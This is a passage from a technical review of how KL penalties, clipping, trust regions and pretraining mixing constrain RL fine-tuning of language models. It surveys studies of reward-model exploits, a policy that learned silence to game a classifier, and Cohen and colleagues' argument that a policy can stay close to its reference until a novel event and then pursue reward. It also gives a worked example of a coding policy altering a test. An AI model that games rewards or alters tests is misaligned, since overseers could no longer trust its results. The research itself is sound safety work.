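One commenter on a forum version of the argument, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, expects both error and utility to be extremely heavy-tailed, perhaps to a similar degree. An enormous reward might then reflect an enormously good response. The commenter concludes that almost any outcome is possible if error and utility aren't independent. That seems right as a criticism of predictions about utility, but the result about reward and KL doesn't need independence.

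### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences that a Llama chat model wrote. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama text. Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the diagnostics were inconclusive about whether the tail met the theorem's definition of heavy.

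They then searched for token sequences that Starling would score too highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own text, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. By this test, the exploit is not worth using, because including it in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.019. (They print 0.026, but their own figures give 0.019.)

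The evidence is reassuring about ordinary responses but weaker about the rare ones that matter here. A sample of 30,000 is too small to reliably reveal behaviour that occurs once in 100 million responses, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Both models are also old and small by current standards.

A bounded reward rules out the unlimited form of this problem. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, as in most RLVR, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy with a KL divergence of 0.13 nats from its reference can gain at most about 0.25 in expected reward. Clipping a reward model's scores would also limit the gain, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it can introduce a new error when the true values are large. For example, if a trading system is trained on clipped profits, a bad loss and a ruinous one can receive the same reward.

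Another remedy is to train the reward model to be pessimistic, so that it doesn't overrate unfamiliar responses. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on such a model performed well despite a large KL, and did better without a KL penalty than with one. The penalty helped a great deal with the ordinary proxy reward. The size of the KL therefore doesn't prove whether a policy behaves well or badly.

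### Penalising large probability ratios

A different penalty can make the trick in the table expensive. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence, which raises the ratio of the two probabilities to a power α above 1:

D_α = [1/(α − 1)] ln E_ref[ (π(y)/π_ref(y))^α ]

The Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. At α = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), which is closely related to the chi-squared penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues. Across the three policies in the table, the KL divergence falls from 0.13 to 0.0027 nats, while the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 9.2 to 13.8 to 18.4.

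Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the gain in reward when the tail shrinks at least as fast as e^{−(t/K)^θ} for some positive θ and K. With θ below 1, this condition covers many heavy tails. It doesn't cover the still heavier tail t⁻², but Hölder's inequality gives a finite limit there for any Rényi order α above 2.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by GRPO against a small reward model, and used a larger reward model as the gold measure. They raised the size of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 to create heavier tails, keeping its sign so that the ranking of responses stayed the same. Gold reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, whereas it rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties with α from 2 to 10.

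The comparison does not separate the type of penalty from its strength. Every run used a coefficient of 1, and the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL, so the Rényi runs also had a stronger penalty. A KL penalty with a larger coefficient might have prevented the collapse too.

Zhang and colleagues accept that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. In their other experiment, they tested whether an attack can produce heavy tails. They fed a policy's tokens directly into an 8-billion-parameter reward model, without the prompt and without requiring the tokens to form readable text. Under a KL penalty, the policy found outputs with unusually high scores, while a separate reward model's scores rose and then fell. Rényi penalties weakened both effects.

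This partly answers the doubt about small samples, since optimisation found extremes that ordinary text doesn't contain. But the scores were heavier-tailed than a normal distribution, which is a much weaker condition than the theorem requires. Also, few developers would feed a reward model raw tokens in this way.

### When the reference model is a guess about a trusted person

Heavy tails are a problem with the reward, but *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) finds a problem with the reference model that would remain even if the reward were bounded.

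Suppose a developer wants a policy that never does anything a trusted person wouldn't do. The developer can't compute the policy's KL from that person, so the reference model is a predictor trained on the person's past behaviour. Good training makes KL(person || predictor) small, which means the predictor assigns reasonable probability to what the person does, but it may also assign some probability to things the person never does. If the person never sends money to strangers and the predictor gives this a probability of one in 1,000, then for a policy identical to the predictor, KL(policy || predictor) is zero but KL(policy || person) is infinite.

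A careful predictor has to leave such gaps. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian predictor that includes every computable hypothesis about how the person acts. Each hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^(−n), where n is its length in bits when written as a program, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. The predictor then updates these weights as it observes what the person does.

For any program that fits the data, there is another that behaves identically until some event E happens and then pursues maximum reward. Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so the data cannot change their relative weight from what it was in the prior. If the switch adds Δ bits to the program, the predictor must give the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about 2^{−Δ} once E occurs. A policy that adopts this behaviour therefore has a KL from the predictor of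 at most about Δ ln 2 nats. For a 20-bit switch, the probability is at least about one in a million and the KL is at most about 14 nats.

According to the theorem, after any unprecedented event there is a policy that earns nearly the highest achievable reward and whose KL from the predictor is small if the event and the reward function are simple to describe. The bound on this KL also includes a constant and the description length of a number that combines the target reward with the probability of the history so far. The bound doesn't depend on how long the policy then acts or on how safely the person behaved. A policy can therefore imitate the predictor and save its KL budget until something new happens.

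More training data helps very little. As the data grows, some simple events that had never happened before occur, so the simplest event that has still not happened takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The size of Δ determines how worrying this is. Even 25 characters of code take 200 bits, which would put the bound at 139 nats, far more than RLHF usually allows for one response. The theorem concerns a single unbroken lifetime in which the policy remembers everything, so the policy incurs this divergence only once. A chatbot that starts every conversation afresh would incur it each time. The argument therefore applies better to a single long task than to short chats.

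The ideal predictor is also impossible to build, and real networks may not become less certain in unfamiliar situations, as it does. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that networks they trained to imitate expert movements in robot control tasks became more certain away from the demonstrations. In one task, operating a door with a robotic hand, the variance of the networks' predictions fell almost to zero there.

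A KL penalty towards such a reference is too strict in new situations, where it holds the policy to the reference's confident but bad guess. For the normal distributions used in these tasks, one term of the KL is the squared difference between the two policies' mean actions divided by twice the reference's variance, so halving the reference's standard deviation quadruples that term. Rudner and colleagues saw slow and unstable learning as a result, and fixed it by using a type of model whose uncertainty grows away from the data. Cohen and colleagues' argument depends on that kind of uncertainty, so fixing one fault may introduce the other. It is an empirical question whether a language model's uncertainty in unfamiliar contexts is more like the ideal predictor's or the robot's.

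### A teacher who learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with no fine-tuning. Mixtral wrote a student's lines in a conversation, and an RL policy wrote the teacher's. Mixtral was also the policy's reference model. After each of the student's replies, the policy earned a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a small classifier judged the reply to be. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

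The researchers had trouble tuning an ordinary KL penalty. Either the policy found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the policy learned nothing. They therefore built a policy network whose total KL over a conversation could not exceed a fixed budget, and trained it with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

The policies learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student usually is too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Because empty turns are short, the policy could collect many of these rewards in one conversation. With a KL budget of 20 nats, it also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more turns. With 10 nats, it couldn't reliably keep both sides silent, but it still used most of its budget to make silence more likely.

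GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. It preferred the teacher played by unmodified Mixtral to the one played by the 20-nat policy in 88.7% of pairs, and to the one played by the 10-nat policy in 84.7%. These figures come from three runs at each budget. Cohen and colleagues discarded a fourth 10-nat run because its policy had learned to earn much less reward. Leaving that run out makes the effect of a 10-nat budget look somewhat more consistent than it was.

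A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the reference model produces it once in about 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the policy's behaviour is further from that of the people who wrote the training text than from Mixtral's, as the argument predicts. But they are guessing about text they didn't examine, and badly formatted web pages could easily have left blank turns in it.

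The experiment supports the claim that RL can steer a predictor into a simple, unwanted pattern with little KL divergence from the reference. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether the highest-reward strategies are simple, because silence would be simple whatever the reward was. The experiment also doesn't include an unprecedented event or a trusted person whose behaviour the reference model was meant to copy.

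### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference model. It keeps only the hypotheses still plausible given the data and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. If one plausible hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives 0.6 and 0.4, the new reference gives them 0.6 and 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks a human for help.

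As long as the true description of the trusted person is among the plausible hypotheses, the new reference never gives an action more probability than the person does. The policy's KL from the reference is then at least as large as its KL from the person, so limiting its KL from the reference also limits its KL from the person. An action the person would never take has probability zero under the reference, so any policy with a finite KL must avoid it. In theory, requests for help also become rarer over time.

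Nobody has built this for a language model. Exact calculation is impossible, and the obvious approximation is a collection of separately trained models. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend that approximation where a mistake could be disastrous, because the collection might miss an important hypothesis. They also expect the method to hold back abilities that exceed those of the people it imitates.

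A more basic difficulty for today's models is that the guarantee excludes only what the demonstrators never do, and people who write web text do lie, cheat and threaten. The method would need demonstrations from people whose conduct the developer trusts, and enough demonstrations to make the reference model useful.

### Wording and plans

Critics often object that a KL penalty, which compares token probabilities, keeps the language natural but does little to restrain the model's goals. For example, a policy could write fluent, ordinary paragraphs that lead up to cheating on the task.

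The KL between whole responses adds up the expected divergence at every token, so it measures changes in plans as well as in wording. The objection that it misses plans is therefore wrong if taken literally. The minimum KL needed to make a plan, or any other behaviour, certain depends only on its probability under the reference model, not on how many tokens it takes.

The KL divergence that a plan adds does not depend on how much the plan matters. Suppose a coding model can either repair a faulty program or alter the test that exposes the fault, and the reference model alters the test 5% of the time. A policy that always alters the test, and otherwise writes as the reference model would after making that choice, has a KL divergence of 3.0 nats from the reference. Suppose another policy always repairs the program but writes in a slightly different style. At each of 500 tokens, the reference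 model gives two words equal probability, and this policy picks one of them 60% of the time. That difference in style adds 10 nats, over three times as much as always altering the test.

A penalty can therefore restrain style more than plans, because style affects many tokens and a plan may depend on only one or two. GRPO's usual penalty, the k3 estimator in the loss, makes this worse because it resists a large increase in a decisive token's probability only slightly more than it resists a mild change of wording.

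The teacher experiment is the best direct evidence. Most of the policies' KL came from the first few turns, while they were establishing the silence. After that, Mixtral also predicted more silence because the conversation was already full of empty turns, so continuing added almost no KL. But silence is as much a change of wording as a change of plan, so the experiment shows that a lasting change can require only a one-off divergence, not that a policy can hide a new aim behind normal prose.

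Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens and trained the policies further with the same total KL budgets. Although this halved the KL allowed per token, empty turns were about as frequent as before with the 10-nat budget and more frequent with the 20-nat budget. The researchers advise developers to watch the total KL over an episode, not the average per token. In the coding example, the decision to alter the test averages 0.006 nats per token over a 500-token response.

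## Do clipping and trust regions keep a policy near its starting point?

Trust regions and clipping limit how far each update moves a policy from its previous version. Neither measures how far the policy is from the original reference model, so many permitted updates can add up to a large change. Even so, policies trained by RL often end up fairly close to where they started, including some trained without a KL penalty, and the limits on each update don't seem to be the main reason.

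### The TRPO constraint

RL algorithms have to judge a new policy from samples that the old one produced. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), do this with the estimate

L(π) = E_old[ A(s, a) π(a | s) / π_old(a | s) ]

Here a is an action, such as the next token, and s is the situation in which the policy takes it, such as the text so far. The ratio corrects for the old policy's choice of actions but not for the situations it reached, so the estimate is accurate for very small changes to the policy and less reliable for larger ones.

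Their theorem limits the possible error. The new policy's expected reward exceeds the old one's by at least

L(π) − C max KL(π_old || π), where C = 4γA_max / (1 − γ)²

The maximum is over all situations, A_max is the largest advantage, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. Both terms are zero if the policy doesn't change, so any update that makes the expression positive is certain to raise the reward. But with γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, C is about 39,600, so a KL of 0.01 nats subtracts 396 from the expression.

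Training with that penalty would be too slow to be practical, so TRPO uses a limit instead. It maximises L(π) while keeping the average KL(π_old || π) below a fixed δ, which was 0.01 in the experiments. The practical algorithm loses the strict guarantee, but simulated robots trained with it learned to hop and walk, which they failed to do under a similar method with a fixed penalty.

After each update, the new policy becomes π_old, and the next update can move up to δ from it. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the bound for RLVR and notes that it holds for either direction of KL, but it still compares the new policy with the previous one. The bound also covers only the reward, so it guarantees nothing about tone, length or caution.

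### PPO's clip

PPO replaces the constraint with a rule that is much easier to program. For each token, let ρ = π/π_old be the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it, and ε is typically 0.2.

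Suppose a token started with probability 0.10 and has a positive advantage. The objective rises until the token's probability reaches 0.12, then stays flat, so the gradient is zero above that point. If the advantage is negative, the gradient is zero below 0.08. The minimum matters when a token has moved the wrong way. If the token with a positive advantage has fallen to 0.07, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient still pushes the probability back up.

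The clip removes the incentive to raise the token's probability past 0.12, but updates for other tokens can still push it higher through the shared weights, and the clip doesn't reverse that. The clip also has no effect on the first gradient step after sampling, when every ratio is 1, so it matters only if training takes several steps on the same batch.

Limiting updates does help keep training stable. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues compared several versions of the algorithm on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best KL penalty towards the previous policy averaged 0.74. With no limit, the average was −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task.

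But changes of 20% compound quickly. If every update raised a token's probability by the 20% limit, it could rise from 0.001 to 0.85 in 37 updates. Repeated cuts of 20% would take a probability from 0.5 to 0.0005 in 31 updates.

### How small steps add up

For a small change Δ in the weights, the KL is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its weights. TRPO relies on this approximation to compute its updates. KL therefore grows with the square of the distance moved. If each of n updates has a KL of κ from the policy before it, the total KL from the starting policy is

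n²κ if every update goes in the same direction

nκ, on average, if the directions are random and independent

At 0.0001 nats a step, 1,000 steps in one direction give 100 nats, while 1,000 random steps give 0.1.

These figures are exact for a policy that outputs a number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Moving its mean by m produces a KL of m²/2 nats, so a step of 0.014 produces about 0.0001 nats. A thousand such steps in the same direction move the mean by 14, whereas a thousand in random directions typically move it by about 0.45.

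A language model is unlikely to reach 100 nats like this, because F changes along the way and the push from the reward usually fades. As shown earlier, a policy can go from 20% to 100% success on a problem with a KL of only 1.61 nats. But the calculation shows that the trust region won't stop the movement. It limits how far the policy moves in each update but not the total distance, so halving the length of each step only doubles the number of updates needed to get equally far.

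Drift from correlation with the reward resembles the first case, and drift from noise resembles the second. Lambert shows the log of the public OLMo-2-7B run, which had no KL penalty. Over about a million episodes the reward climbed, while the KL from the reference model rose and then wandered. We would expect this pattern if a steady push gave way to noise, but one curve can't establish that this happened.

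Lambert also describes a newer trust region, DPPO (2026), which ignores a token's gradient if the policy being trained has moved too far from the one that generated the samples. It measures the gap by the difference between the two probabilities rather than their ratio, because ratios can become very large for rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002, its ratio doubles and PPO would clip it, although the probability has barely changed. PPO would allow a rise from 0.5 to 0.59, which is a much larger difference. Using the difference makes sense for stability, but it gives rare behaviour more room to change. Any limit on differences that allows a rise from 0.5 to 0.59 also allows a token to go from 0.0001 to 0.01, a hundredfold increase, in one update.

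### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose that on-policy training, in which the policy learns from its own current responses, favours solutions close to the starting model. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. Some models were trained using GRPO with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty, and others using supervised fine-tuning on correct answers. For mathematics and chemistry, those answers came from other models. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, including tests of general knowledge, truthfulness and programming.

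They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that RL and supervised fine-tuning could reach between the new task and the old benchmarks. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed with RL but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply for mathematics.

To find out what predicts forgetting, they used a much smaller problem that they could train to completion hundreds of times. A small network learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many different policies were perfect. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A quadratic curve in each of the following quantities explained this share of the variation in forgetting (R²):

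| Change from the starting model | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

The 0.96 figure comes from this toy network, though Lambert quotes it in a lecture without saying so. The fit with forward KL was 0.71 for the language models.

They also built an "oracle" dataset for the digits, with labels drawn from the perfectly accurate distribution closest in KL to the starting network. (Their appendix prints this as a forward KL, which would be infinite for every candidate. The reverse KL gives the filtered model described earlier.) Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL did, and fine-tuning on labels from an RL-trained network caused about as much as RL. In this setting, then, forgetting depended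 on the distribution the network learned rather than on the training algorithm.

A further comparison on chemistry tested two features of RL separately: training on the policy's own responses and lowering the probability of wrong answers. Training only on the policy's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. An offline method that also lowered the probability of wrong answers behaved like ordinary supervised fine-tuning. So the benefit seems to come from training on the policy's own responses.

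Shenfeld and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why training can keep a policy close to its starting point even when the reward doesn't depend on closeness. If each update fully fits the policy to its own successful responses, training with a 0/1 reward ends at whichever always-successful policy is closest to the starting one in reverse KL. The proof assumes that the set of possible policies is convex, which they acknowledge is generally not true of neural networks.

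The assumption of a full fit also matters, because real training takes gradient steps. Suppose a policy gives two correct answers probabilities of 20% and 10%, and one wrong answer 70%. If it has one adjustable score per answer, the gradient at first raises the likelier correct answer's score twice as fast as the other's. If training follows the gradient in tiny steps, the ratio between the two correct answers grows from 2:1 to about 14:1 by the time the success rate reaches 99%, whereas the filtered model would have kept it at 2:1. Yet the policy's reverse KL is 1.34 nats, only about 0.2 above the minimum for that success rate.

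### Retaining by Doing

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) agree in *Retaining by Doing* that on-policy data reduces forgetting, but they doubt that KL predicts forgetting so well. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic game (Countdown). They then measured the average drop in accuracy on the other tasks, plus mathematics and two safety tests.

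For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers lowered the other scores by 28 to 38 points, depending on which of three tasks it was trained on. GRPO lowered them by 3.4 points when the training task was instruction following. It didn't lower them when training on either of the other two tasks, and it improved performance on those tasks more than supervised fine-tuning did.

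The GRPO runs updated the policy immediately after sampling, so clipping was never active. Removing the KL penalty (β = 0.05) made little difference, except for the Llama models trained on instruction following. So in most of these runs, neither clipping nor the KL penalty explains why the models forgot so little.

Across all their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between forward KL on the new task and forgetting was 0.52. A correlation isn't directly comparable with R². Squaring it gives 0.27, so a straight line in KL explains about a quarter of the variation. The results for Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, given as KL and then the drop in points, show where the relationship fails:

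| Training data | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model's answers | 47.8; 6.2 | 9.2; 11.9 | 846.6; 29.5 |
| Starting model's own correct answers | 25.0; 3.0 | 3.0; 14.0 | 896.1; 19.5 |
| Current policy's answers (GRPO) | 1.5; 0.6 | 0.4; 0.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

GRPO has the smallest KL and the smallest drop in every column. But of the two supervised methods, the one with the larger KL forgot less on MMLU and Countdown. KL is an even poorer guide to forgetting across tasks. GRPO's KL on Countdown was nearly 12 times as large as the KL from training on the starting model's own answers on MMLU, yet GRPO lost 0.9 points while the other method lost 14.

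Pooling tasks is a harsh test of KL because KL depends on the length and format of the answers. Chen and colleagues also estimated it from only 100 examples. KL may be more useful than 0.52 suggests for a developer comparing runs on one task, but the figure is still a good reason not to treat any particular KL as safe.

The result in the middle row also fits poorly with *RL's Razor*. The starting model's own correct answers are roughly samples from the filtered model, so they are the closest thing to an oracle dataset for a language model. Training on them still caused heavy forgetting, likely because the researchers drew only five answers per prompt and trained on them twice, so the model may have fitted those answers instead of the full distribution. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned the task less well, even with more passes.

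Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass mostly solved the problem. Supervised fine-tuning then matched or beat the accuracy of training on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. This is the paper's most practical result, because the method needs neither RL nor new samples at every step.

Chen and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a simulated policy made of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. RL could move the second curve to its target without changing the first, whereas supervised learning took probability from the old curve to cover the new target. With a single curve, RL caused slightly more forgetting than supervised learning. RL also caused forgetting when the new target was far enough away, so on-policy training doesn't always protect old behaviour.

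### When nobody measures the property

*RL's Razor* gives developers a single measure to watch, forward KL on the new task, so they don't have to list everything that might change. If it stays low, old abilities have probably survived. But forward KL predicts average benchmark scores, and a habit can disappear without raising it much. For example, cutting a caveat's probability from one in 1,000 to one in a million adds only about 0.006 nats.

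*Retaining by Doing* supports changing the source of the data instead. This also requires no list of properties, but it gives the developer no reliable way to measure how much has drifted.

Both papers have some evidence beyond tests of knowledge and skill. Chen and colleagues measured how often an automatic judge preferred their models' conversational answers to GPT-4's. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate was 41.6% before training, 42.0% after RL on Countdown, and zero after supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues compared their trained models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with those of the starting model. On a scale where 1 means the same structure, the RL-trained model scored 0.94 and the fine-tuned model scored 0.56.

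This is decent evidence that on-policy RL does less unintended damage than supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers, but much weaker evidence that any particular habit will persist. Under random rewards, as described earlier, a model trained on its own responses came to write code far more often. Even a policy that matched the filtered model exactly would lose behaviour associated with failure, like the plain-word explanations in the earlier example.

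### Pulling towards the start and the current policy together

A developer can combine a trust region with an anchor to the starting model in one penalty. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, subtract

β [ α KL(π || π_0) + (1 − α) KL(π || π_t) ]

from the advantage, where π_0 is the starting policy, π_t is the current one, and α sets the balance between them. They prove that this is equivalent to a penalty towards a single reference between the two, proportional to π_0^α π_t^{1−α}. The best next policy is

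π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_0(y)^α π_t(y)^{1−α} e^{A(y)/β}

The reference therefore follows the policy part of the way at every update, unlike the occasional resets described earlier.

Repeating the formula shows where this leads. If every round reaches its optimum and the scale of the reward stays fixed, the policy settles at

π(y) ∝ π_0(y) e^{r(y)/(αβ)}

This is the optimum of an ordinary KL penalty with coefficient αβ. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, values from the paper's experiments, the effective coefficient is 0.005. The term for the current policy slows convergence but doesn't change the final policy. If α = 0, only the trust region remains. This amounts to resetting the reference at every update, so the policy keeps changing as long as its responses earn different rewards.

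Their experiments are consistent with this. On a dataset of helpful dialogue, with rewards from a language model judge, lowering α improved performance and lengthened the responses. At α = 0 the responses became needlessly long, and 8% of them lacked the marker that ends a response. The judge may have rewarded longer answers, so length wasn't necessarily an unrewarded property. Still, the experiments show fairly directly that a pull towards the current policy alone doesn't hold behaviour in place.

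The method did well with a small positive α. Adding both penalties to PPO while keeping its clip raised the share of helpful-dialogue responses preferred to the starting model's from 80.9% to 90.4%. He and colleagues then replaced RL with supervised training on the policy's own responses, weighted by the formula above. This version averaged 92.4% across summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, against 85.2% for GRPO. Most of the advantage came from summarisation, and the two were nearly level on harmlessness.

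They explain the gains by saying that a moving reference lets the policy reach good responses that the starting model hardly supports. This can only apply to responses that are rare but possible under π_0, because whenever α is above zero, the formula gives zero probability to anything π_0 never does. They also report more reward for a given KL, but for the weighted method they measure KL from the moving reference. Since that reference follows the policy, this KL doesn't show how far the model ended up from its starting point.

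Response length is the only possibly unrewarded property they report for several methods, and the results are mixed. In a separate experiment with a trained reward model, the combined penalty kept average length closer to the starting model's on one conversation benchmark, at 1,358 against 1,340, while GRPO raised it to 1,559. On a second benchmark GRPO stayed closer, averaging 2,038 against the starting model's 2,051, and the combined penalty averaged 1,963.

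## What do pretraining data and replayed examples protect?

Pretraining-data mixing and replay train the policy on text the developer chooses besides the RL prompts, so what they protect depends on what that text contains. By contrast, a KL penalty compares the policy with its reference only on the RL prompts, and a trust region compares the policy only with a recent version of itself.

### The combined objective in InstructGPT

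Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, call their version PPO-ptx. It maximises

E_RL[ r(x, y) − β ln( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E_text[ ln π(z) ]

The first average is the usual KL-penalised reward, with the supervised fine-tuned model π_SFT as the reference and β = 0.02. The second average is over documents z from GPT-3's pretraining data and rises when the policy gives those documents a higher probability. Setting γ to zero leaves ordinary PPO with a KL penalty.

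The training code processes 64 episodes at a time, where an episode is one prompt with its response and reward. It computes the PPO gradient and the pretraining gradient, multiplies the pretraining gradient by γ = 27.8, and adds the result to the PPO gradient.

Each run used eight pretraining examples per episode, or about two million over 256,000 episodes. γ sets the strength of the pretraining term. Because that term is an average, adding examples makes it less noisy but not stronger. The noise still matters, because with four examples per episode and the same γ, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training.

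### How far mixing repaired the benchmarks

Ouyang and colleagues added the pretraining term because PPO had made GPT-3 worse at several standard tests. These are the scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, questions that need reasoning over a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
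| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing in pretraining data (PPO-ptx) recovered all the performance that PPO had lost on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of what it had lost on DROP and translation. It also raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. It helped much less on DROP when the prompt had no worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2.

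Some of the original drop in F1 may come from longer answers rather than lost skill. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose points even when its answers are correct. That change in style is still drift for a developer who cares about unrewarded behaviour.

The recovered performance also declined slowly as training continued. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

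Human raters liked PPO and PPO-ptx responses about equally, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on prompts that customers had originally sent to GPT-3 models.

### Old habits return as well

The pretraining term pulls the policy towards web text, whether or not the developer wanted to keep the habits that web text teaches. The same evaluation includes several such habits, measured here on the 175-billion-parameter models with no instruction about how to behave:

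| Measure | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender, entropy in bits | 0.735 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| CrowS-Pairs, entropy in bits | 0.410 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| Toxicity score of continuations | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| TruthfulQA, answers both true and informative | 25% | 75% | 69% |

The first two tests measure how evenly a model splits its probability between two versions of a sentence, such as one with "he" and one with "she". The split is reported as entropy, and 1 bit means the model has no preference. PPO made the models more certain of one version, and mixing returned the entropy to within 0.01 bits of its value before PPO at all three model sizes. This is the clearest sign in these results that mixing can restore a property nobody was training for.

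Mixing in pretraining data worked only in contexts that resemble ordinary text. When the prompt told the 175-billion-parameter models to be respectful, CrowS-Pairs entropy was 0.362 for GPT-3, 0.270 for PPO and 0.243 for PPO-ptx, so mixing left the policy slightly further from GPT-3. Pretraining documents rarely open with an instruction to an assistant, so the pretraining loss does little to directly constrain the policy's behaviour after one.

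Mixing in pretraining data had no consistent effect on toxicity. With the respectful instruction, the toxicity score was 0.205 under PPO and 0.196 under PPO-ptx. When the prompt asked for offensive language, mixing lowered the score slightly for the largest model but raised it from 0.382 to 0.512 for the 6-billion-parameter model.

Mixing in pretraining data did harm on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, the share of true and informative answers was 19% for GPT-3, 52% for PPO and 29% for PPO-ptx, so mixing undid most of the gain from fine-tuning. The largest model lost much less, perhaps because it had more capacity to keep both the pretrained and the fine-tuned ways of answering.

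### Raising the KL penalty instead

Increasing β worked less well than adding the pretraining term, though it is simpler. Ouyang and colleagues tested larger values of β on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with no pretraining term and with the original GPT-3 as the reference model. Even at β = 2, a hundred times the normal value, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. Setting γ to 20 or more recovered both scores and reduced the reward only slightly.

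The KL penalty and the pretraining term in this comparison differ in both the text they act on (customers' prompts versus web text) and the direction of the KL (reverse versus forward). The text seems more likely to explain the result, because a penalty as large as β = 2 should keep the policy so close to the reference on customers' prompts that forward and reverse KL are nearly equal there. But no run tested the two differences separately.

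Training with pretraining data mixed in still needed a KL penalty. Human ratings were best when the penalty coefficient β was about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at β = 0 and β = 2.

### Next-token loss as a forward KL

For text with distribution μ, the average next-token loss over whole documents is

−Σ μ(z) ln π(z) = KL(μ || π) + H(μ)

where H(μ) is the entropy of the text. Training can't change H(μ), so lowering the loss is the same as lowering the forward KL from the text to the policy. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, use this identity to treat pretraining and fine-tuning as one kind of training on different data.

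The direction of the KL divergence matters for skills that the policy is about to lose. Suppose the reference model shows a skill in 10% of its responses and training makes it rarer, as with the warnings in the earlier example. The table shows both divergences and how strongly each pushes the skill back up, measured by the slope of the divergence with respect to the skill's log-odds.

| Skill's share under the policy | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) | Push from reverse KL | Push from forward KL |
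|---|---|---|---|---|
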